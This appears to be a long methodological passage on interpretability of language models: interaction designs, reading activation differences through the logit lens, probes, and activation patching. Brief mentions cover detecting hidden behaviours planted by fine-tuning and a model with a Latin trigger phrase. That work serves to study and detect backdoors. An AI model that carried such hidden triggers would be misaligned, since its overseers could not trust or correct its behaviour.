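Early brain-imaging studies used the same logic. Researchers added a process to a task, subtracted the brain activity measured during the simpler task, and attributed the rest to the added process. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), a review from that field, calls this "our first misconception". Friston and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that pure insertion fails in the brain. In their experiment, recognising an object activated the inferotemporal cortex, a region on the lower side of the brain. Retrieving the object's name strongly changed this response, but name retrieval by itself had no effect on the region. A study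 of name retrieval alone would have missed the region's part in naming objects.

A transformer can violate the assumption even though its residual stream is a sum, because each layer's output depends nonlinearly on what earlier layers wrote. A feature that enters early can therefore alter any of the later processing. For example, in "hot dog", the word "hot" changes how the model processes "dog".

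### Measuring the interaction with four conditions

A researcher tests the assumption by varying two features and running all four combinations. In the made-up example below, each activation has two entries, the first for food and the second for heat.

| Noun | cold | hot | hot − cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, −2) | (1, 2) | (1, 4) |
| dog | (0, −2) | (7, 2) | (7, 4) |

The dog prompts alone would suggest that "hot" adds 7 to food and 4 to heat. The cat prompts show that the effect on heat is general but most of the effect on food depends on the noun. Subtracting the cat row's difference from the dog row's gives the interaction, (6, 0), which would be zero under pure insertion. Here it isolates the effect specific to the combination "hot dog" and removes heat, which averaging over foils could not do.

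All four conditions are necessary. Suppose the researcher skipped "cold dog" and checked whether the change from "cold cat" to "hot cat" plus the change from "hot cat" to "hot dog" equals the whole change from "cold cat" to "hot dog". The two changes always add up to the whole, because the activation for "hot cat" cancels. Sternberg makes this objection to a test that two brain researchers proposed, in which each task adds one process to the previous one.

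Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, applied the four-condition design to language models. The analysis writes each activation as

h = μ + aA + bB + abI

where a and b are +1 or −1 depending on the value of each feature, μ is the overall average, A and B are the separate effects of the two features, and I is the interaction. For the food entry above, let a be +1 for "hot" and b be +1 for "dog". Then μ = 2, A = 2, B = 1.5 and I = 1.5. The effect of "hot" is 2(A + I) = 7 with "dog" and 2(A − I) = 1 with "cat". If I were larger than A, the two effects would have opposite signs.

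Shu's prompts stated the colours of two people, as in "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of them. The two features were the two people's colours. The table shows the interaction's share of the total, measured in attention outputs at three depths. This share is the squared length of I divided by the sum of the squared lengths of A, B and I.

| Model | Shallow | Middle | Deep |
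|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9% | 49% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 82% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 65% | 42% |

At the middle depth, the effect of changing one person's colour tended to reverse when the other person's colour changed. The two difference vectors, one for each colour of the other person, had average cosines of about −0.4, −0.8 and −0.6 in the three models. A researcher who found the direction for Lina's colour using only one colour for Niko could therefore have it backwards for Niko's other colour. Averaging over both of Niko's colours would leave only A, the average effect, and miss the interaction. In a second task, about grammatical number, the interaction stayed below 10% at all three depths, so a single subtraction would lose little.

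Much of the colour interaction seems to have come from repeated words, since "red" appears twice when both people are red. When Shu expressed the matching properties with different words, the interaction's share fell from 48% to 6% in Qwen and from 56% to 8% in Llama, so a four-condition design still needs a list of everything else that differs between the conditions.

Interactions also occur in ordinary text. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took words that can be either nouns or verbs, such as "walk", and split their average activations into an effect of the word, an effect of being a noun or a verb, and an interaction. They did the same for nouns used as subjects and objects. Across six models, the interaction grew from less than 1% of the total at the embedding layer to between 5% and 24%. For nouns and verbs, it was larger than the general noun–verb effect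 in every model. The noun–verb difference for a single word would therefore tend to be mostly specific to that word, so there is good reason to average over many words.

A small interaction in a network may not reflect anything in the language. Houghton and colleagues also trained simple networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction. The nonlinear networks often learned a small interaction even from those languages, with a median share of about 0.6% in the widest networks.

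### A checklist for judging a contrast

1. Are the prompts available in full? A description such as "harmful and harmless requests" isn't enough to look for confounds.
2. Do the tokens line up? Run both prompts through the model's tokeniser, because two words of similar length can have different numbers of tokens. Then compare the first token and the token at the read position.
3. What does the model predict next at that position? If the predictions differ, a result from the late layers may show little else.
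4. What differs in every pair besides the feature? More pairs won't remove such a difference, and will make it stand out more clearly from the noise.
5. Is there a control pair that contains the suspected confound but not the feature? If the control gives the same result, the confound may explain it.
6. If there are several foils, what do they all have in common? The conclusion can't distinguish the intended feature from the absence of that common property.
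7. Does the result hold for new pairs, preferably ones that somebody else wrote?
8. Did the researcher vary a second feature? If not, the result applies only to the setting of the original prompts, such as "hot" before "dog".
9. How did the researcher choose the examples? A few clear cases picked from hundreds show that a contrast can work, but not how often it does.

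## Reading the difference between two activations

The simplest use of a matched pair is to turn its difference vector into words. This method extends the logit lens, which nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the output matrix, as if the activation had come from the last layer. In GPT-2, this gave words that made sense.

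Common words can crowd out the interesting ones, however. In the middle layers of Phi-2, the logit lens gives "not", "made" and "more" for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Tuomi therefore reads the difference instead:

1. Run both prompts and save the residual stream at the chosen position after every layer.
2. At each layer, subtract one activation from the other to get d.
3. Multiply d by the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
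4. List the tokens with the highest scores, which go with the first prompt, and those with the lowest scores, which go with the second.

This requires no training. Tuomi also skips the layer normalisation that the model applies before its output matrix. Including it leaves the top five tokens the same but reorders the lower-ranked ones.

Du, Gao and colleagues (*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, 2026) had already used this operation on two reasoning models. They asked for either a "detailed" or a "concise" reasoning process on 200 maths problems, then averaged the activation differences at the last token. About halfway through the layers of one model and three-fifths of the way through the other, one end of the list had words such as "detailed" and "extensive", and the opposite end had "concise" and "shorter". The readout may partly repeat the input, since "detailed" and "concise"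 were in the prompts. "Extensive" and "shorter" are better evidence that it reflects the meaning of the prompts.

Unlike Tuomi, Du and colleagues normalised d before reading it. Normalisation scales all vectors to the same length, so a tiny difference can produce as convincing a list as a large difference can. A researcher who normalises d should report its original length separately.

### Positions, heads and MLP blocks

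The same four steps work at any position where the two prompts line up. Comparing positions shows where a distinction first appears and where it turns up later.

The same methods also work on the output of a single component. A researcher can save a layer's attention output in both runs, subtract one from the other, and multiply the difference by the output matrix. Subtracting the attention output from the change in the residual stream across the layer gives the MLP block's output. Because the attention output is a sum over heads, a researcher can also read each head separately. Reading a component shows only what that component added, not everything accumulated in the residual stream so far.

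For the hot-dog pair, Tuomi read the residual stream at "dog" and at "was". The table gives examples from both ends of the list. A dash means no clear words appeared.

| Position and end of the list | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", hot end | hot, molten | fried | flavor | vendor, stand |
| "dog", cold end | – | Breed | – | whine, Paw |
| "was", hot end | hot, fiery | boiled | tast | tast, charred |
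| "was", cold end | – | – | euth, Paw | grooming, shudder |

("Tast" and "euth" are fragments of words such as "tasty" and "euthanise".)

At first, both positions show only temperature. Food appears at "dog" by layer 5, and the component readings suggest that it comes from the layer 4 MLP. At that layer, the difference between the two MLP outputs at "dog" has a length of 20.0, compared with 3.8 for the attention outputs, and "fried" appears only in the MLP reading. The ten neurons that contribute most to the food direction supply only about 10% of it, so no single neuron is responsible.

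One attention head then seems to carry the information forward. At layer 5, head 19 at "was" gives "dog" 91% of its attention in the hot run and 74% in the cold run, and it writes food words such as "cooked" and "eaten". From layer 8, the difference at "was" clearly shows food words such as "fried" and "crispy". The animal words become clear around layer 20. These readings suggest a route from "dog" to "was", which Tuomi then tested by patching.

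The layer where d is longest isn't necessarily the most important, because the residual stream grows with depth and lengths at different layers aren't comparable. Cosines can also be misleading, since two activations with a high cosine can still produce very different outputs. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the output matrix holds (0, 2) for "money" and (0, −2) for "fishing", the logit difference is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second. If these are the only two options, the model switches from 98% "money" to 98% "fishing".

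Real models behave somewhat like this. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared activations at words such as "bank" in sentences about rivers and about money. In three models with up to 32 billion parameters, the activations for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then partly converged. The predicted next words, read with the logit lens, differed most in the final layers. Swapping the late activations still changed the output, so the small remaining difference still affected the prediction. The study included only pairs with clearly different predictions, which makes the late divergence in predictions less surprising but doesn't explain why the activations became more alike.

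### Which parts of the difference matter

The hot-dog readings contain at least three concepts: food, animals and temperature. To separate them, Tuomi built a direction for each concept from prompts of the form "The X was".

- Edibility is the average activation for foods, such as "steak" and "burger", minus the average for objects, such as "rock" and "chair".
- Petness is the average for pets, such as "puppy" and "kitten", minus the average for the same objects.
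- Temperature is "hot X" minus "cold X", averaged over nouns such as "soup" and "coffee".

Reading these directions through the output matrix gave words that fit the labels, such as "delicious", "adorable" and "steam". At layer 20, the hot-dog activation was 21 higher than the other activation along edibility, 20 lower along petness and 15 higher along temperature.

To find out which of these matter, Tuomi took the cold-dog run, moved the activation at "was" towards its hot-dog value along one direction at a time, and let the rest of the run continue. The table shows the food share, which is the probability of food words divided by the combined probability of food and animal words. It was 0.00 without any change, and adding the full difference raised it to 1.00.

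| Layer | Edibility | Petness | Temperature | Edibility and petness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Temperature was a large part of the difference but did not contribute to the model's prediction of food. This makes sense, since a hot dog is still food when it is cold. A researcher who had read only the difference might have concluded that temperature affected the prediction.

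Edibility and petness both mattered, but at layer 20 neither had much effect without the other, so testing components one at a time there would have missed both. By layer 24, edibility alone brought the food share to about half.

To check whether the two effects simply add up, it helps to convert the food share from a probability to log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of food to animal probability. At layer 20, edibility alone brings the log odds to about −3.5 and petness alone to about −4.6. Their expected combined effect depends on the starting food share, which rounds to 0.00. If it was 0.25%, the log odds started at −6, and adding the two effects would give −2.1, a food share of only 11%. The observed 98% would then mean that each change strengthens the other. If the starting share was six in a million, the log odds started at −12, and simple addition would give 98%.

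The three directions also depend on the nouns Tuomi chose. They overlap (Tuomi gives a cosine of 0.37), so moving an activation along one direction can change its component along another. The result comes from one pair of prompts in one model.

Tuomi's readings of metaphor show another way a label can be wrong. One pair compared "The ice in the bucket was extremely cold. The temperature was" with "The reception at the party was extremely cold. The atmosphere was". The metaphorical end gave "tense" and "mood". For "bright", describing a school class, it gave "gifted" and "grades". The difference vectors for "bright" and "cold" were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.06), and Tuomi found no single direction for figurative language. But the prompts name the new topic with words such as "atmosphere" and "child", which would make the vectors differ even if the model also had a general representation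 of metaphor.

### When a word stands out from chance

Any vector, even a random one, produces a ranked list of tokens, so Tuomi uses a threshold to judge whether the top token reflects more than a chance match.

Suppose that a share f of d's squared length lies along the vector for one token, and that the rest of d points in a random direction. The cosine between d and that token's vector is then about √f. In a space with D dimensions and V tokens, the best chance match between a random direction and any token, at either end of the list, has a cosine of about √(2 ln(2V)/D). The random part of d has only a share 1 − f of the squared length, so the token stands out when

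√f > √(1 − f) × √(2 ln(2V)/D)

Solving for f gives the threshold:

f* = 2 ln(2V) / (D + 2 ln(2V))

Phi-2 has 2,560 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 51,200 tokens, so 2 ln(2V) is about 23.1 and f* is about 0.89%, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.094. A token can therefore be readable even if it accounts for a very small part of the difference.

At "was", food words stayed below 0.7% in layers 10 to 16, but "delicious" reached 1.9% by layer 24, about twice the threshold. At "dog", "fried" ranked first at layer 5 with only 0.6%. A token can rank first without passing the threshold because the ranking uses dot products, which are larger for tokens with long vectors. For example, a token with a cosine of 0.08 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.16 per unit of d, while a better-aligned token with a cosine of 0.14 and a vector of length 1 scores only 0.14.

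This makes "fried" weaker evidence than its rank suggests, but doesn't show that it was a coincidence. The threshold is the same for every token, whereas Tuomi was looking for food words. If 100 of the 51,200 tokens were food words, a random ranking would put one of them first about once in 500 tries. But a researcher who looks through 32 layers has 32 chances to find one. Real activations also aren't random in every other direction, so the threshold works better as a rough guide than as a significance test.

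Averaging over several foils reduces the random part of d, which can bring a weak word above the threshold. With the five foils described earlier, the food reading at "dog" rose to about 1.3 times the threshold in Pythia-1.4B but stayed below it in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### An unreadable difference is not an absent one

In Qwen, no food word reached the top ten at "dog", even after averaging. To see whether the distinction was missing or only unreadable, Tuomi trained a linear probe on activations for ordinary nouns to separate foods such as "bacon" from animals such as "rabbit". The probe classified every held-out noun correctly. At "dog", it put the probability of food at 1.00 in "hot dog" and 0.00 in "cold dog". The results in Phi-2 and Pythia were nearly the same.

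The probe succeeds because it can use whatever direction best separates its examples, while the readout works only if a large enough part of d aligns with individual tokens. If the food–animal difference is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, none of them stands out. But the probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher must already suspect that food is involved, whereas the readout needs only the two prompts.

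In the Qwen result, the probe might be responding partly to the word "hot", since hot things are often food. Applying the probe to "hot cat" would test this.

Other researchers have found similar gaps between what activations contain and what the output matrix shows. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) examined how a model counts items in a prompt. A linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly from averaged activations (R² = 0.997), but the logit lens read the correct count from them at most 23.4% of the time. The model never computes these averages at any one position, but even at the last token, where the model gives its answer, the logit lens reached only 41.6%.

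An unreadable difference can still change what a model does. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) took average activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the averages on prompts without them, for tasks such as forming plurals. Adding the resulting vector to a new run could make the model do the task with over 90% accuracy. But the vector's top 50 tokens were mostly meaningless fragments. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of them were correct answers, depending on the model. Nadaf's explanation is that the vector carries an instruction, which later layers turn into an answer.

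A probe can also score well even when the activations don't contain the information it is meant to detect. When Nadaf trained a small nonlinear probe to name the colour of an object, the right colour was among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. A control probe trained on shuffled labels scored 88–99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can do well by guessing them every time. Researchers should therefore test a probe on new examples and also compare it with one trained on shuffled labels.

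Tuomi compared real and invented mountains in Phi-2. The model gave heights for both Mount Cook, which exists, and "Mount Silverhorn", which doesn't, with about equal confidence. The difference vectors gave words such as "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook, but only numbers such as "1100" for Silverhorn. Phi-2 may well have no facts about Silverhorn to retrieve, but the readout can't establish this because it would also miss a fact whose words fell below the threshold.

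### Correcting for the layers in between

The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent a concept in the same direction as the last layer. Suppose instead that a middle layer stores "food" along the first axis, and later layers rotate it onto the second. If d = (3, 0) and the vector for "tasty" is (0, 1), the logit lens gives "tasty" a score of 0. Applying the rotation first turns d into (0, 3), which raises the score to 3.

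*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates such a correction for each layer. The lens measures how small changes at that layer affect the final residual stream, averages these effects over a thousand prompts, and stores the result as a matrix J. A researcher can then read Jd instead of d. The lens can find meaningful words in earlier layers than the logit lens can, though roughly the first third of the network remains hard to read.

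The Jacobian lens doesn't always make activation differences easier to read. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared models containing a hidden behaviour with the original model. Applied to the activation differences, the lens ranked the relevant words higher when the behaviour was a fixed reply or a favoured topic, but not when it was compliance with harmful requests. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) points out that no lens of this kind can show a difference that exists only in the attention weights, because these lenses read only the residual stream.

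### The same contrast in five networks

Even when the words are clear, they may be specific to one network. Tuomi read four contrasts in five versions of Pythia-410M, a small open model. The contrasts were a wonderful versus a terrible film, hot versus cold metal, tomorrow versus yesterday, and speaking French versus Japanese.

The networks' top-ten lists had little in common. Their average Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, was 0.08. A typical pair of networks therefore shared one or two tokens out of ten (one shared token gives 1/19, or 0.05, and two give 2/18, or 0.11). For the French side, several networks gave "Alger", but the next word in their lists varied between "France", "Québec" and "Belgium". The film contrast gave "capturing" in one network and "tail" in another.

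Tuomi found that words for the intended concept scored higher than words for its opposite in all 20 combinations of network and contrast, by 2.8 to 5.9. Tuomi concludes that researchers should check whether d separates the two concepts and not attach much importance to which tokens rank first.

The four reruns come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which varied both the random starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches. Tuomi mentions only the difference in starting weights. *PolyPythias* also flagged one of the reruns Tuomi used, seed 3, as an outlier because of its accuracy and sudden jumps in its training loss. The starting weights alone may therefore not explain the low overlap.

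Three of the four contrasts also break Tuomi's matching rules. Tuomi read the difference at the final tokens, which are "hot" and "cold", "tomorrow" and "yesterday", and "French" and "Japanese". Those words may account for some of the separation and some of the fragments, such as "morrow". The film contrast is better matched because both prompts end in "I". It also separated the concepts in every network while giving very different tokens, so the main finding doesn't depend entirely on the mismatched pairs.

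Larger models might agree more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. Predictions drifted apart early in training, and only the larger models later moved back towards agreement. Agreement was also less reliable for content words, the kind researchers hope to see in a readout.

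### Selected examples and small models

Tuomi used no model larger than Phi-2, did most of the detailed work on that model alone, and published hand-picked readings. Tuomi also judged by eye whether a list of tokens was coherent, which makes it easy to see a pattern in a list that contains two or three suitable words by chance.

A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing the target words before looking at the readings and reporting their ranks for every pair tested. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored their readings this way, by the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls.

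## Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests whether a difference between two runs affects the output, by copying an activation from one run into the other.

### The procedure

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* illustrates the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" (answer: "Paris") and "The Colosseum is in" (answer: "Rome").

1. Clean run: run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
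2. Corrupted run: run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: run the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the one saved from the clean run. All later layers then work with the replaced value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest, such as each attention head, or each combination of layer and position.

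As with difference vectors, the two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* advises starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and then moving to smaller ones, such as single heads. The last step is path patching, which passes the replaced value to only one chosen later component. Suppose head A affects the answer and head B takes input from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B strengthens or weakens the effect. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching can distinguish them.

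The usual score for a patch is

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. As a made-up example, let the logit difference be 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If patching one head raises it from −2 to 1, the effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the head restores half of the gap. If patching another head lowers it to −3.2, the effect is −0.2, which means that this head works against the right answer.

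The score becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar results. If the gap between them is only 0.1, a stray change of 0.2 produces a score of 2. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) therefore discarded every pair with a gap below 0.5.

### Restoring and corrupting

The procedure above, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, is called denoising. If the clean answer returns, the patched activation was sufficient to restore it. The reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run, is called noising, even when it involves no random noise. If the clean answer disappears, the original activation was necessary for it.

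The same formula works for noising, but low scores then mark the important components. With the made-up numbers above, suppose inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 4 to −1. The score is (−1 + 2)/6 = 0.17, so the swap removed 83% of the gap.

The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which determines the answer. In the table, 1 stands for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one.

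| Run | A | B | C, if it needs both A and B | C, if either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If C needs both A and B (an AND case), restoring A alone doesn't restore C, because B is still corrupted. Denoising one component at a time therefore misses both A and B, while noising finds them. If either A or B is enough (an OR case), corrupting A alone doesn't disrupt C, because B is still clean. Noising one component at a time therefore misses both, while denoising finds them.

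Both cases are interactions, so the four-condition calculation used for "hot" and "dog" applies. The result is C's value with both components clean, minus its values with only A clean and with only B clean, plus its value with neither clean. This equals 1 for AND, −1 for OR, and 0 if the effects of A and B add up. At layer 20 of Phi-2, edibility and petness behaved much like an AND case, because neither had much effect without the other.

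In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the disagreement between noising and denoising to sort the connections inside a model. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. They tested the labels in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a much-studied task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary".

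The connections behaved as labelled. Removing one OR connection barely changed the output. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from parts of the model with the same function, which suggests that these parts can substitute for one another. The AND connections usually came from parts with different functions.

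The labels depend on the threshold the researcher sets for deciding which connections matter. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some additive connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping about the same number of connections in each direction.

A sufficient component may also depend on many others. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron raises the score for "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects the contributions of the head and both words. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies the neuron, the head and both words.

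Each direction can miss effects that the other reveals, so it is worth running both. Nguyen and colleagues ran both on models that apply rules to facts step by step. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they looked for heads that affect the choice of the next fact or rule, and patched the top 30 (about 3% of all heads) at the token just before the choice. Restoring these heads recovered nearly all of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, and corrupting them removed most of it. Both effects were much weaker for most of the heads that gather facts and rules from the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many heads carry the same information, so restoring a few is not enough, and other heads compensate when a few are corrupted.

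### Self-repair

When researchers disable part of a model, other parts often compensate. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant.

In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads help write the correct name in the indirect-object task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that switching off all three changes the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Eight backup heads compensate for their loss, so this 11% change could lead a researcher to underestimate how much the name movers matter. Switching off the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

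Testing each head separately in the intact model gives two false negatives here. The name movers look weak because the backups compensate for them, and the backups look weak because they do little while the name movers are working. But compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it replaced about 70% of the lost effect, and point out that the remaining 30% is often large enough to notice.

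Gong and colleagues propose a way to find backups:

1. Switch off a candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Switch off the heads already known to matter, such as the name movers.
3. With those still off, switch off the candidate too and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

A candidate whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.9 is probably a backup, while one whose effect is 0.9 both times is important but isn't compensating for anything. In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead began by switching off other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The method's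 results therefore depend on which heads are switched off, not just on the amount of damage. But a researcher has to know some of the important heads before using it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components, which compensate when something breaks, are already active in the intact model, where they push against the answer. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

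Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of values and measured how much each later component supported the verdict. They describe each value by a number λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. A later component's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = c + γλ

As a made-up example, let c = 0.5 and γ = −1. The contribution is −0.5 in the intact model, 0.5 at the halfway point and 1.5 after a full swap. The component responds to the neuron in the same way throughout, and its opposition fades as the neuron's signal weakens. A researcher who saw only the change from −0.5 to 0.5 might wrongly think the component had switched on to repair the damage.

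Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at new values fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The proportion of negative slopes may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that raise or lower the scores of words for truth and falsity. But in the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the line, all with negative slopes.

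Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero, or to its average over a dataset, puts it at a different λ for each prompt, so on their account the amount of apparent repair will vary too. Swapping in the partner's value always puts it at λ = −1.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that normally suppress the answer did so less. A second test suggests that these two kinds of compensation work differently. When the researchers blocked only the direct input from the retrieval heads, the suppressing heads still weakened, but the backup heads barely responded. The backup heads must therefore have responded to changes that reached them through other components.

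If corrupting a single component has little effect, this is only weak evidence that the component doesn't matter. Restoring it in a corrupted run, or corrupting it together with its likely backups, gives a fairer test.

### Random noise or a different word

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making the corrupted prompt. One replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other keeps the prompt and adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Meng and colleagues used the second method in 2022 to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers.

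Zhang and Nanda tested this with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at once, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was much less distinct with word replacement, and the peak with noise was two to five times as high.

Part of the peak came from restoring several layers together. In the original noise set-up, restoring three, five or ten layers at once gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers may work together, as in an AND case, so the result applies to the group and not to any single layer.

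On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name ("John" in the example above) and patched every head in GPT-2 Small. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads of each known type they detected when measuring the effect by the probability of the correct name.

| Type of head | Known heads | Detected with replacement | Detected with noise |
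|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy the right name to the output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative name movers, which lower its score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which detect the repetition | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction heads, which also help detect it | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The counts were closer when Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference, but the two kinds of corruption still detected different heads.

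They prefer word replacement because a model's embeddings never contain random noise during training, so the model may not process it normally. The name movers provide some evidence for this. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 58% of their attention to the right name. After word replacement they did the same, but with the names' roles swapped. After noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after word replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently removed the information about which name was repeated and also damaged other processing.

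Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss every result obtained with noise, and they suggest using it when no replacement with the same number of tokens is available. In some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. The amount of noise also matters, because a model can still give the right answer with slightly less of it. Word replacement has a limitation too, since a patched run mixes activations from two prompts and can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce.

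A later comparison found that noise can also make effects look smaller. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a three-word Latin trigger. They corrupted the trigger either with noise or by replacing it with neutral English words, then restored the residual stream at the last token. The two methods agreed in the late layers, but noise gave much lower scores in the early layers. Kulumba and colleagues explain that the heads in layers 4 to 7 still had to combine the trigger's tokens, but noise had made their input meaningless.

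Zhang and Nanda tested only one direction, restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. Chen et al. and Nguyen et al. have since used both directions.

### Choosing what to measure

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because a probability can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. After word replacement, the right name from the clean prompt had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as detected, so one of the two negative name movers, which lowered it by 0.022, was missed. Zhang and Nanda detected both with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

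The logit difference also doesn't measure effects that are equal for both answers. For example, a head that raises the scores of all names equally helps the model produce a name, but has no effect on the difference between "Mary" and "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this measure can make a patch look helpful when it only damages the model. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Rome" a logit of 10 and "Paris" a logit of 6, a difference of −4, while the clean run has a difference of 4. If a patch scrambles the output so that both words have a logit of 5, the difference rises to 0 and the effect is 0.5. The patch appears to have restored half of the answer, even though the logit for "Paris" has fallen. A researcher can catch this by checking the two logits separately.

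### The corrupted prompt determines what patching can find

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so changing the corrupted prompt changes what the experiment tests, even when the clean prompt stays the same. The first three examples below come from Heimersheim and Nanda, and the last two from *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters.

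| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Processing of the landmark |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | Processing of the language |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Selection of the requested fact |
| The number of a's in apple is | The number of a's in ada is | Processing of the word |
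| The number of a's in apple is | The number of p's in apple is | Processing of the letter to count |

In both counting examples the right answer changes from 1 to 2, but for different reasons.

The choice of word to corrupt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

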